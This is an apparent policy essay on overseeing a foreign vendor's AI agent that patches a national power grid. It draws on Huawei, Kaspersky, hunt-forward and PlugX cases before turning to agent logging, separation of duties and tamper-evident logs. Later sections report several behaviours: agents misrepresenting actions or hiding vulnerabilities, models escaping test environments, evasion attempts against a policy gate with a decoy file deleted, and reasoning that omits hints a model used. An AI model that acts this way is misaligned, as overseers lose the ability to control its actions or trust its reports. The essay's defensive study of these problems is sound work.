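HCSEC had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, eight years after its first attempt. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was still matching builds as a special project for Britain, not as a normal result of its engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* again gave a figure of eight, for 2020, and recorded Huawei's promise to supply matching builds for all the network products it sold in Britain from that December. Reproducible builds, which give anyone who repeats them the identical program,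 would have made the comparison routine.

A match between the source code and the binary would not have made the equipment safe, because the code was poor. The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out that such a match provides no assurance of quality or security. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later version had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating to 2006.

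Huawei's repairs needed inspecting too. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei patched them within the agreed time. But the patch also added a command that switched off other layers of protection. A test for only the original flaws would have missed this.

The NCSC blamed the defects on bad engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. This finding was useful to a government that had worried about sabotage, but source code rarely shows why a flaw is there, since a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless one. Any attacker who found the flaws could also exploit them, whoever had put them there. The board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

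The NCSC argued, reasonably, that finding so many problems showed the arrangement was working. Britain knew more about its Huawei equipment than most customers know about any supplier's products. It understood the equipment's weaknesses well enough to tell Huawei how to fix them, and did so in one case in 2019.

Yet American trade restrictions did more than anything the inspectors found in Banbury to change Huawei's position in Britain in 2020. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019. The listing also covered HCSEC, because the centre was part of Huawei's British company, and it delayed some of the inspectors' tools and equipment. Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it running. Huawei had meanwhile begun replacing American components, so the inspectors faced redesigned products. When the United States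 tightened its rules again in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer get enough assurance about some products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

### Why open code did not save Kaspersky's American business

In 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security banned federal agencies from using Kaspersky's products over alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Kaspersky then designed its own inspection scheme, whereas in Britain the government decided what the inspectors examined. The company promised an independent review of its source code and internal processes, and three "transparency centers" in the United States, Europe and Asia (Fortune, 2017).

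The first centre was in Zurich. According to Fortune (2018), Kaspersky also promised to store user data in Switzerland, log every access to it and let an independent organisation review the logs. By late 2020 the company was processing user data in two Zurich data centres, according to its *Global Transparency Initiative status update* (2020). Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia* lists Europe, the United States and Canada among the regions covered. The data included suspicious files that Kaspersky's products had picked up on customers' machines. Antivirus software resembles an AI agent in that it has to read many files to do its job and sometimes sends one back to its maker.

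Kaspersky later opened more centres, including one in the United States, and invited state agencies and regulators to visit. Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers* describes the reviews as read-only. According to B2B Cyber Security, visitors could still compile the source code and check that the result matched the modules Kaspersky distributes. HCSEC took years to achieve this with Huawei. Visitors could also see a list of the software's components and the results of outside audits. Kaspersky says the centres also show its threat detection rules, and that it publishes figures on law enforcement requests twice a year.

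No government appears to have published the results of a visit in nearly as much detail as the British reports. The public evidence is mostly Kaspersky's own descriptions and auditors' certificates, so outsiders can tell what the company offered to show but not what a sceptical official concluded.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to American customers and, from the end of September, from sending them updates. The department reasoned that Russia could use its legal power over the company to obtain Americans' data, or to make Kaspersky install malicious code or withhold updates. Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on the political climate and theoretical concerns, not on an evaluation of its products. The company had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, but the department considered its proposals insufficient.

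The American case was about what the Russian state could require of the company in future, which an inspection of its code could not settle. A visitor to Zurich can establish what the software contained on the day of the visit, but antivirus software often changes several times a day, and an order from Moscow could have affected the next update. The move to Switzerland could not rule out such an order either, because a government can give orders to people within its reach wherever the servers are. The access logs might have exposed misuse if they were complete and their reviewers were independent, but only after the data had gone.

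Because of the ban, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers in September 2024, and another company's antivirus program, UltraAV, appeared in its place. Kaspersky had told customers that UltraAV would take over their protection, but many said they had not expected it to install itself. Although the replacement was not malicious, it showed that a vendor with a permanent update channel can replace the program that reviewers have inspected.

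American AI vendors raise the same difficulty for a European host. The grid operator could read every line of the vendor's harness and still not know whether an American court would order the vendor to hand over the transcript. Inspection can settle a dispute about what a product contains, but not one about whose orders the supplier must obey. Settling that requires a legal answer, or an arrangement that leaves the supplier with little to hand over.

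### Foreign teams beside host staff

In "hunt forward" missions, American military teams go to a partner country at its invitation to search its networks for malware, intruders and vulnerabilities, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101* (2022). The teams come from the Cyber National Mission Force and work beside the host's staff in the host's offices. Cyber Command describes the missions as strictly defensive.

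Lithuania has hosted at least two operations by American cyber teams. The first ended in May 2022, after three months of work on defence and foreign ministry systems, according to U.S. Cyber Command. In the second, which ended in 2023, the Americans worked with the interior ministry's technology department. Lithuania chose which networks the teams analysed. U.S. Cyber Command said the country had "identified and prioritized" them.

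U.S. Cyber Command gives an example in which the American team found a vulnerability on a partner's network and the partner removed it itself, using the team's advice. If that is the usual practice, it is a sensible division of labour, because the partner does not have to work out afterwards what the team changed.

The visiting American teams say openly that they are there partly for their own country's benefit. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America* reported that Brigadier General Reid Novotny told a conference the point was to "learn something on someone else's network" and bring the information back to protect American ones. He did not name the host country. U.S. European Command's *Partnership in Action* reported that, after a mission in Croatia, the force's commander made a similar point about returning with insights. It also reported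 an American's praise for the Croatian cyber centre that worked beside the team. A host may well think the exchange fair, since the same intruders often attack several countries.

Much less is public about the terms. The official announcements praise the cooperation but do not specify who controls the search tools, whether the host may examine them, which data the team may copy, or who keeps the logs. The governments may have agreed on all of this in private, but other countries cannot easily borrow terms they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether the hosts checked what the team took home.

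Even the number of missions is uncertain. In 2024 the force's commander, Major General Lorna Mahlock, cited more than 60 deployments and operations in 28 countries since 2018, including 22 deployments in 2023, according to MeriTalk (2024). In January 2026 U.S. Cyber Command (2026) gave a lower total of more than 55 deployments to 27 countries, with hunts on over 75 networks. The two sources may have counted different kinds of mission.

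A Lithuanian engineer sitting beside an American colleague can ask why a search includes the minister's mailbox and object before it runs, which no later inspection allows. But the engineer sees only what is on the screen. If a tool also copies files in the background, only a record of the tool's activity will reveal it.

### Asking each country before deleting malware

The removal of the PlugX malware most resembled an AI agent installing a fix, because a foreign company's server sent commands that changed other people's computers. PlugX lets its operators control an infected machine and steal information from it. The US Justice Department attributes the version used here to a hacker group that the Chinese government paid.

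In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took control of a server from which malware-infected computers got their instructions. By the time it published its findings, it had recorded about 2.5 million infections in more than 170 countries, according to Security Affairs. Its researchers found they could send a command to make the malware delete itself. They could probably have started at once, but they worried about the legal consequences of a private company changing computers all over the world, The Record reported. They left the decision to each country's authorities and called the procedure "sovereign disinfection".

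Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia appealed publicly for countries to come forward, and 34 asked for its logs to identify infected networks at home. Of the countries that replied, 22 were interested in having the PlugX malware removed, and ten went ahead. Sekoia built a website where a participating country could log in, see figures on its infected machines, and choose which networks or ranges of internet addresses to clean. When a machine at a selected address contacted the server, it sent back the deletion command and logged the event. The Paris prosecutor's office and a cyber unit of the French Gendarmerie supervised the campaign.

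The server sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 internet addresses, an average of nearly 11 per address. Neither figure gives the number of computers, because a whole office may share one address and a laptop may use several in a week. The log also records only that the server sent a command, not whether the malware was removed.

The American part of the operation is the best documented. The FBI tested the French commands before using them and confirmed that they worked, did not affect the computers' legitimate functions and collected no content. The Justice Department obtained nine warrants from a court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department does not explain how this number relates to Sekoia's totals, so the figures cannot safely be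 added or subtracted.

The operation relied on the court's permission instead of the owners'. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an FBI agent's sworn statement for the ninth warrant, was under seal at the time. SecurityWeek noted that the owners of the infected computers did not know about the operation, and the FBI arranged for their internet providers to tell them. "Sovereign" consent therefore meant that the state decided, and a company with an infected machine might have had no say. Acting without the owner's consent is easier to defend for a small deletion command than for an agent that reads a utility's files.

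Sekoia mostly used the simpler of two methods, which deletes the malware from the computer. The other would also have cleaned connected USB drives, but it required running more complex code on strangers' machines. Because PlugX spreads through USB drives, a computer cleaned by the simpler method could be reinfected from one. Sekoia's researchers had accepted from the start that they could not eradicate PlugX completely.

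### What carries over to an AI agent

National authorisation also works well for an AI agent. The participating countries chose the networks, and the grid operator can likewise choose its 400 servers. But the FBI could test Sekoia's command in advance because it was short and fixed. An agent composes its commands as it works, so nobody can test its 20,000 tool calls in advance. The operator can approve beforehand where the agent may act and what kinds of action it may take, and it can test each patch before installation, but most of the agent's other actions will be untested.

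The hunt forward missions suggest dividing the work so that the guest searches and the host makes the changes. The operator's staff already do part of this by approving each patch. Watching the search is harder, because at one tool call every 13 seconds, an engineer beside the agent could follow its general direction but could not think about each request. Hosts can also question a human guest and compare the answers with what they saw. An agent can explain its actions too, but the operator would need an independent record to check the explanation against, because it comes from the system under examination.

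Matching code to the running program works for the patches and for the ordinary software around the model, such as the harness. The Huawei case shows that a government should ask early for the complete source and a build that its inspectors can repeat themselves. It also shows that inspection is slow when a vendor has not prepared for it. HCSEC struggled in 2019 when Huawei supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators. It examined each product about once every two years, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks after Mythos 5.

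Matching helps much less with the model. An inspector can read a line of Huawei's code and work out what it does, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in that way. The model's behaviour also depends on the text it receives. The same model with the same harness may read three files on one server and three hundred on the next because of text in a configuration file. Proof that the agreed model ran would therefore not show what it did on either server.

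An AI agent also changes the order in which people learn of a flaw. HCSEC normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. When a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, HCSEC could withhold the details from Huawei until Britain had dealt with the risk, as it did in 2019. Auditors that year recorded three minor reports that had reached Huawei too early. An AI agent's vendor has the details of a flaw in the grid on its servers before the operator reads about it.

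## Deciding what to record and who records it

The vendor starts with most of the evidence, but the host can collect its own. Somebody could record what the agent does at six points between the model abroad and the servers at home, and each point captures something the others miss. The grid operator has to choose among them before the work begins. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that if nobody collects evidence before an incident, it will not exist afterwards. The company finds that its customers lack logs of prompts, model versions and agents' decisions.

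### One tool call in six records

Suppose that on the second day the agent finds that server 212 still accepts an outdated form of encryption. An engineer approves a fix, and the agent asks the harness to run a maintenance script that will turn off the old encryption and restart the service. The script first backs up the server's whole configuration folder to the machine where the harness runs. The folder holds 38 files, one of which contains a database password. The script then edits the settings file, but the restart fails and the service keeps accepting the old encryption. Because of a bug, the script reports success anyway.

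The vendor's transcript contains the agent's plan, its request to run the script and the script's reply that the job is complete. A reader would conclude that the server is fixed. The transcript omits the 38 files because the script did not list them. But only the transcript contains the agent's reasoning, so it is the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the software's settings determine how much of the transcript the user sees. The vendor stores the transcript and could alter or delete it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote, warns that agents may also misrepresent their actions or conceal vulnerabilities they have found.

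The harness can log the exact command, when it started and finished, and everything the script printed. The transcript may contain less, because a harness often shortens long output before returning it to the model. For server 212, the harness has the same request and false report of success as the transcript, because it cannot see what happened inside the script. Whoever runs the harness could change its log, and so could the vendor if it can update the software remotely. The agent might also be able to change it. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents, and in all four the controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed the agent's input. If the harness kept its log with those privileges, the agent could reach it. The four agents were general-purpose assistants that people run on their own machines, so a vendor's security product may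 be better built, but the operator would have to check.

A gateway is software under the host's control that sits between the harness and the servers. Every tool call has to pass through the gateway, which checks the call against the host's rules, forwards or refuses it, and logs the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting the check at this point. It applies an old security principle called complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access instead of trusting a user who has logged in once. For server 212, the gateway logs that the agent's account asked to run the script, that a named engineer had approved the fix, and that the rules permitted it. The gateway would have refused a request addressed to the 401st server. It doesn't record the agent's reasons or what the script does after the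 request is forwarded. The operator's administrators could alter this log, but the vendor could not unless somebody had given it an account on the gateway.

The gateway's log is complete only if the agent has no other way to reach the servers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises limiting an agent's network access to a strict list of destinations where possible, and sending any traffic it needs through a monitored gateway. The guide is mainly for companies that train and test very capable models, but the agencies say it may also suit organisations that deploy them. The gateway they describe controls network connections. Unless it can also interpret tool calls, it will log that something contacted server 212 but not which script the agent asked for.

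With detailed logging switched on, the operating system of the machine where the script runs records each program that starts, the account it runs under and the files it opens or writes. The operator would see from this log that the script had started a copying program and that 38 new files had appeared on the disk. Few organisations log in this much detail by default, because a busy machine may open thousands of files a minute. The log would not contain the agent's reasons or the contents of the files, and anyone with administrator rights on the machine could switch it off or delete it. Many organisations therefore send each entry to a separate log server as soon as the system writes it.

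Network equipment records which machines contacted each other, when, and how much data passed between them. Here it logs six megabytes going from server 212 to the harness machine, followed by only a few kilobytes to the vendor's address abroad. This is good evidence that the whole backup did not leave the country at that point. But a password is only a few bytes, so one could go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic to the model, and encryption hides the contents. The network record also doesn't cover what happens within a single machine. Its advantage is that it is kept on separate equipment, where neither the agent nor the vendor should have an account, although the operator's network team could alter it.

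Only server 212 can supply direct evidence of the effect. Its log records the login by the agent's account, the edited settings file and the failed restart, and a simple connection test confirms that the service still accepts the old encryption. If the operator has switched on logging of reads, the log also lists the 38 files that were read. But the agent needs extensive rights on this machine to install a fix, so this is also the log it can most easily damage. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a malicious insider who asks an update-installing agent to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

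On server 212, the agent's intention, the command and the effect were all different, even though nobody falsified anything. An operator with only the transcript would have closed the job with the flaw still unfixed and a password in the wrong place. The six agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, and alerts when an agent's behaviour departs from its stated intentions. Both measures require records from different sources.

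Vendors' recent experience is a reason not to rely on their transcripts alone. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed over the summer that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened. If they are right, the companies missed most of these escapes despite having full access to their own models' transcripts.

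### What each entry should contain

No settled standard specifies what an agent's log should contain. In November, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, still listed monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work. NIST is also studying how the usual methods of identifying and authorising users should apply to agents.

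The lists that do exist overlap a good deal. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, asks that each log entry establish what kind of event happened, when and where, what caused it, how it turned out, and who or what was involved. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, relays a list from a security vendor's guide that is specific to agents. It adds the person who authorised the action, the data the agent accessed and how sensitive they were, and the outcome of any check against the rules. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants prompts, tool calls, decisions and the agent's internal reasoning. Applied to server 212, the common fields look like this:

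| Field | Entry for server 212 | Where the operator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own account, and the version of the harness and model | Gateway and harness; the vendor has to supply the model version |
| Human authoriser | The engineer who approved the fix | Gateway |
| Action | Run the maintenance script | Harness or gateway |
| Parameters | Server 212, old encryption off, restart the service | Harness or gateway |
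| Data touched | One settings file edited, 38 files copied | Operating system or server 212 |
| Result | Success according to the script; restart failed | Harness for the script's report, server 212 for the failure |
| Time | Start and end of the call, and of each effect | All six, if their clocks agree |

If the agent uses an engineer's account, the log won't show which of them took each action. The six agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does something similar on the open web, signing its requests so that the receiving site can confirm where they came from.

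Even when an agent's identity is reliable, the log can mislead. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and approves payments with the agent's rights. The audit log looks legitimate because the agent's account did approve the payments. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each action traced from the person who delegated the task, through the organisation that set up the agent, to the tool that carried it out. They ask whether the person's instruction covered the particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the agent had valid credentials. By that test, the engineer who approved a change of encryption on server 212 had not approved copying the password file.

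For most of the 20,000 tool calls, the authoriser will be whoever approved the three-day job. The authoriser field is more informative for the few hundred calls that change something.

The data touched is the hardest field to fill in. The six agencies recommend recording what information each tool retrieves, but concede that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring, as the maintenance script did. This field therefore has to come from the operating system or the target machine, and somebody has to match it to the right tool call. With one call every 13 seconds, a 20-second error in server 212's clock would make the failed restart appear to belong to a different call.

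### Keeping the agent away from the log

Control AU-9 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Control AC-5 requires it to separate duties so that, for example, the people who grant access do not also run the audit system. The Australian Signals Directorate applies both ideas to agents, recommending that they run where they have no write access to logs and that any request to delete a log be held until a person has reviewed it.

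For the grid operator, this means that neither the agent nor the vendor should be able to write to the host-side record, and the engineers who approve the agent's work should not administer that record. The second rule also protects the vendor, because an engineer who approved a patch that brought down a substation might have as much reason to alter the record as the vendor would.

Jing, an independent researcher, built a system along these lines and measured how well it worked. A *planner* drafts each action. A *policy gate* allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An *executor* runs only what the gate has approved, and an *auditor* reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log, which Jing calls a ledger. Each approval works only once and covers only the exact file the gate examined. The system verifies the file with a hash, a short fingerprint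 that changes if the file changes.

The test set had 313 actions, from ordinary file work to attempts to get around the rules. With no controls, 98.3% of the workable evasion attempts succeeded. The full system cut this to 30.8%. Also running the agent in a sandbox, a confined area that the operating system enforces, cut it to 7.7%, so the division of duties did not achieve that result alone. The combination also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing repeated the relevant attempts on the real one, the rate was 7.6%, but different attempts succeeded.

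In one of these cases, the agent deleted a decoy file outside its permitted area. The sandbox neither blocked the deletion nor produced an error, so a log of refused actions would not have included it. Jing knew about it only because the decoy was gone.

Jing instructed three current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to require approval before anything dangerous, but they still let through 94.7% of the evasion attempts. There is little reason to expect better from an instruction to keep an honest log. Jing also cites a warning that separation of duties fails if agents can approve one another's requests, so an operator that uses a second agent to approve the first agent's requests needs to make sure the first cannot influence it.

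### Whether the log is complete

A log is complete if it contains every relevant action. Completeness differs from integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries. Hash chains and witnesses help protect a log from tampering, but they cannot add an action that was never recorded.

Jing's ledger should contain four entries for each action: the gate's decision, the execution, a receipt and a closing note. When the test actions ran one after another, all four were there every time. When several processes wrote to the ledger at once, records disappeared without warning:

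| Simultaneous writers | Records lost before the repair | Records lost after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

Another 12 entries were damaged, and the software that read the ledger skipped such entries without reporting them. The repair made each process wait its turn and confirm that its entry had reached the disk before continuing. Jing ran the repaired version five times at each level and lost nothing, but each write took about four and a half times as long.

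A single agent that makes one tool call every 13 seconds would seldom cause two writes at the same moment. But agents can start other agents to handle parts of a task, and an operator in a hurry might well assign eight agents to 50 servers each. If the operator then lost even 9.66% of 20,000 entries, about 1,900 would be missing, and no one could tell from the log which ones.

Jing's percentages come from one program on one Windows computer, so another product could do much better or worse. Jing found four faults in the system, all by running it rather than by reviewing the design. This fault did not appear until Jing tested the ledger under load, so the grid operator would be wise to test its own log with as many simultaneous agents as it expects to use.

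A log can also stop recording while the agent keeps acting. Jing broke parts of the system in 32 tests, for example by making the ledger impossible to write to, and the system refused to act in 28 of them. In the other four, it could have acted when it should have stopped. Deciding whether an agent should stop when its log fails is easy if the agent is scanning source code, but harder if it has taken down a service to patch it and has not yet restored it.

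The log's growth causes trouble more slowly. With four entries per tool call, the three-day job would produce 80,000 lines. In Jing's original version, finding a recent approval among 50,000 lines took 164 milliseconds because the software read the whole file each time. Searching from the end cut this to less than one millisecond, but older entries, which an investigator will often want, still took 228 milliseconds to find.

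Separate records let the operator look for gaps by comparing them, which is impossible with a single record, however well protected. If the harness lists 20,000 tool calls and the gateway lists 19,940, then 60 calls either bypassed the gateway or passed through it but are missing from its log, and someone can find out which.

### Secrets, volume and old equipment

A log that captured everything on server 212 would contain the database password. The full record of the three days would hold at least as many secrets as the vendor's transcript, and an intruder could find them all in one place. The Australian Signals Directorate says this concentration of sensitive information makes agent systems attractive targets, and Pirch and colleagues note that sensitive data can turn up in intermediate messages not meant for the user. Google's published approach to agent security treats logs as needing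 protection themselves. Each extra recording point adds another copy of this data to protect.

The operator can reduce the risk by keeping less. It could log that the agent opened the password file but not keep the contents, or store only a hash of each file. A hash can later prove which version of a file the agent read if a copy of that version survives. Without a copy, an investigator cannot tell from the hash what the file contained. The operator might reasonably keep full contents for changes, which are few, and only names and hashes for reads. But then it could not tell whether a file that has since vanished contained instructions that misled the agent.

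Agents' logs are large and repetitive, which adds to the expense and, the six agencies warn, makes it hard to pick out anything meaningful. Because the harness keeps resending the earlier exchange, 20,000 messages of 400 kilobytes each would fill eight gigabytes, nearly all of it duplicate text. Storing each new piece of text only once would make these logs far smaller. The detailed operating system logs are harder to compress this way, since each of the 400 servers opens different files. Johnson reported that Chris Painter, the president of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to sift.

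Industrial equipment often records too little. Many of the controllers that operate switches and pumps have little memory for logs, soon overwrite what they have, and do not record reads. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still common, has no field for the user's identity, so a controller that receives a Modbus command cannot record whether an engineer or an agent sent it. The operator therefore has to rely on the gateway and the network record in front of the controller to trace the command, and on physical measurements, such as whether a breaker opened, to determine its effect.

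The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Work on a national grid hardly fits that description, though governments have gone ahead with similar projects since the guide came out in May. The operator can follow the advice more easily for a machine that cannot record what happens to it, by leaving that machine off the list of 400.

### The dispute over the agent's reasoning

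The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning, but the vendor may not hand it over. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and withheld the raw text. Its reasons included competitive advantage, since a rival can train its own model on raw reasoning, and safety. OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works best if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users the reasoning without that training. Anthropic began summarising the reasoning of its Claude 4 models in 2025, and said this was to prevent misuse. It invited customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team, so the restriction was at least open to negotiation.

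Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called OpenAI's decision a step backwards at the time, arguing that people who build on a model need to see how it handled their instructions. A government has more reason to object, because it would be letting an agent into critical systems while a foreign company kept the agent's working notes and supplied a summary probably written by another model.

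OpenAI's safety argument is a good reason not to train the model's reasoning to look acceptable, but not a reason to stop a vetted national agency from reading it in confidence. The commercial argument is harder to dismiss, because a vendor cannot easily tell whether a customer has passed the text on. As a compromise, the vendor could preserve the raw reasoning and release it after a serious incident, but the host would have to trust that the vendor had kept it intact.

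The host may also lose less than it seems by not having the agent's reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and checked whether models' reasoning mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had used it. Newer models' reasoning may reflect what they do more faithfully, but it is still weak evidence of why an agent acted and no evidence of what happened on server 212.

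The grid operator can establish what the agent read, changed and sent without seeing its reasoning. The reasoning would be most useful for explaining an odd choice, such as why the agent opened a map of the control network during a job about encryption. Even without it, the operator has some evidence, because everything the agent read on the servers passed through a harness on the operator's own network. If the agent had followed an instruction in a configuration file to fetch the map, a full harness log would contain that instruction.

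## Making the log tamper-evident

Even when the agent and the vendor are shut out of the host-side record, the operator's staff can still change it, and the vendor can still change the transcript. A *tamper-evident log* lets either side detect that somebody has altered or deleted an entry. It cannot prevent tampering, because whoever controls the disk can overwrite the file. The methods are decades old, and recent designs for AI agents mostly combine them without adding new cryptography.

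### Chaining the entries together

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint called a hash. In a *hash chain*, the log software computes the hash for each new entry from that entry's text and the previous hash. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, then h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, e₃). Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and all earlier ones.

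Take four entries from server 212, where the maintenance script reported success although the restart had failed. Suppose an administrator later changes the third entry to hide the failure. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's account logs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Settings file edited | b094 | b094 |
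| 3 | Restart failed (changed to "restart succeeded") | 2fd8 | e65a |
| 4 | Agent's account logs out | 91c3 | 0d7b |

If the administrator changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain gets e65a for the third entry, finds 2fd8 in the log, and knows where the problem is. If the administrator also replaces the last two hashes, the log looks consistent, but it now ends in 0d7b, so anyone who kept the original final hash, 91c3, can tell that it has changed. A copy of a recent hash therefore has to be kept somewhere the administrator cannot reach. The copy also makes it possible to detect entries deleted from the end of the log. Recomputing the chain would not reveal such a deletion, because the first three entries form a valid chain without the fourth.

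*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, keeps such a chain on a different machine from the agent. Its software recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and its type. It can also export the latest hash to storage that cannot be changed. Without that copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

### Protecting entries from before a break-in

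An intruder who takes over the logging machine at noon can rewrite every entry made since the machine last sent out a hash, possibly the whole morning's. Schneier and Kelsey's late-1990s paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to protect those entries too.

The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key. When the machine writes an entry, it uses the key to compute a short code over the latest hash in the chain. It then hashes the key, keeps the result as its new key and erases the old one. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 12,000 finds only the key for entry 12,001. The intruder can delete earlier entries but cannot produce valid codes for replacements. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property *forward integrity* in 1997. The trusted computer still has the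 first key, so it can derive all the later ones and check every code.

The method does not protect entries written after the break-in, when the intruder controls what the machine logs. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge this limit. They also say the method is worth using only if the machine lacks a fast and reliable connection to the trusted computer, since otherwise it can send each entry there at once. The grid operator's data centre has such a connection, but a server in a remote substation may not. They add that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

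The shared key is a weakness between a host and a foreign vendor, because anyone who can check the codes can also forge them. If the operator held the first key to the vendor's log, the vendor could claim that the operator had written the incriminating entries. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the two abilities with public-key cryptography. The writer signs with a private key, and others can check the signatures with a public key that can't be used to forge them.

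### Proving one entry without handing over the log

Suppose the operator wants to show the vendor that the first of the 20,000 entries in the gateway's log is genuine. With a hash chain, the vendor would need a hash for every later entry, about 640 kilobytes in total, to compute the final hash from the first entry. That is manageable, but larger logs are harder. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that a chain might require 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million. The paper's own method needed three kilobytes.

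They used a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For the four entries from server 212, it looks like this:

```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
      1   2  3   4
```

The letters a to d stand for the hashes of the four entries. The log software hashes a and b together to get g, hashes c and d together to get h, and hashes g and h together to get the *root*. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies its text along with d and g. A reader who already has the root hashes the text to get c, hashes c and d together to get h, and hashes g and h together. If the result matches the root, the supplied text is what was logged. If the operator supplies "restart succeeded" instead, the reader gets a different c and therefore a different h, and the result doesn't match the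 root.

The list of extra hashes is called an *inclusion proof*. Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash, so a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. The gateway's log has 20,000 entries, which is between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768), so a proof takes at most 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes. A log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

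Privacy matters more to a grid operator than the proof's small size. The proof contains hashes of the other entries but not their text, so the operator can show the vendor the failed restart without revealing a network map. Hashes hide short, predictable entries less well, because a reader can guess the text, hash the guess and check whether it matches.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown since somebody last looked. Suppose the vendor noted the root, g, when server 212's log had two entries. When the log has four, the operator supplies h, and the vendor checks that g and h together produce the new root. If they do, the first two entries are still there, unaltered and in order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, puts the maximum size of a consistency proof at one hash more than for an inclusion proof. For the gateway's log, that maximum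 is 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. The vendor could note that log's root on the first evening and check on the third that nobody had changed the first day's entries.

Tamper-evident logging is fast enough for this use. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single 2009 processor core, so it would have processed the three days' entries in under 12 seconds. They also showed how a log's operator can delete old entries by agreement and prove that nothing else was deleted, which would help a host that has to discard data after a fixed period.

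But somebody has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the party keeping the log knows nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry without risk. They assume at least one incorruptible auditor. An operator gains very little from a tamper-evident log if it never compares the log's roots.

### Witnesses

An operator could keep two logs, one in which the restart failed and one in which it succeeded. It could show the first to its own regulator and the second to the vendor, and give each a root and valid proofs. This is called a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could do this in their system, so its users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

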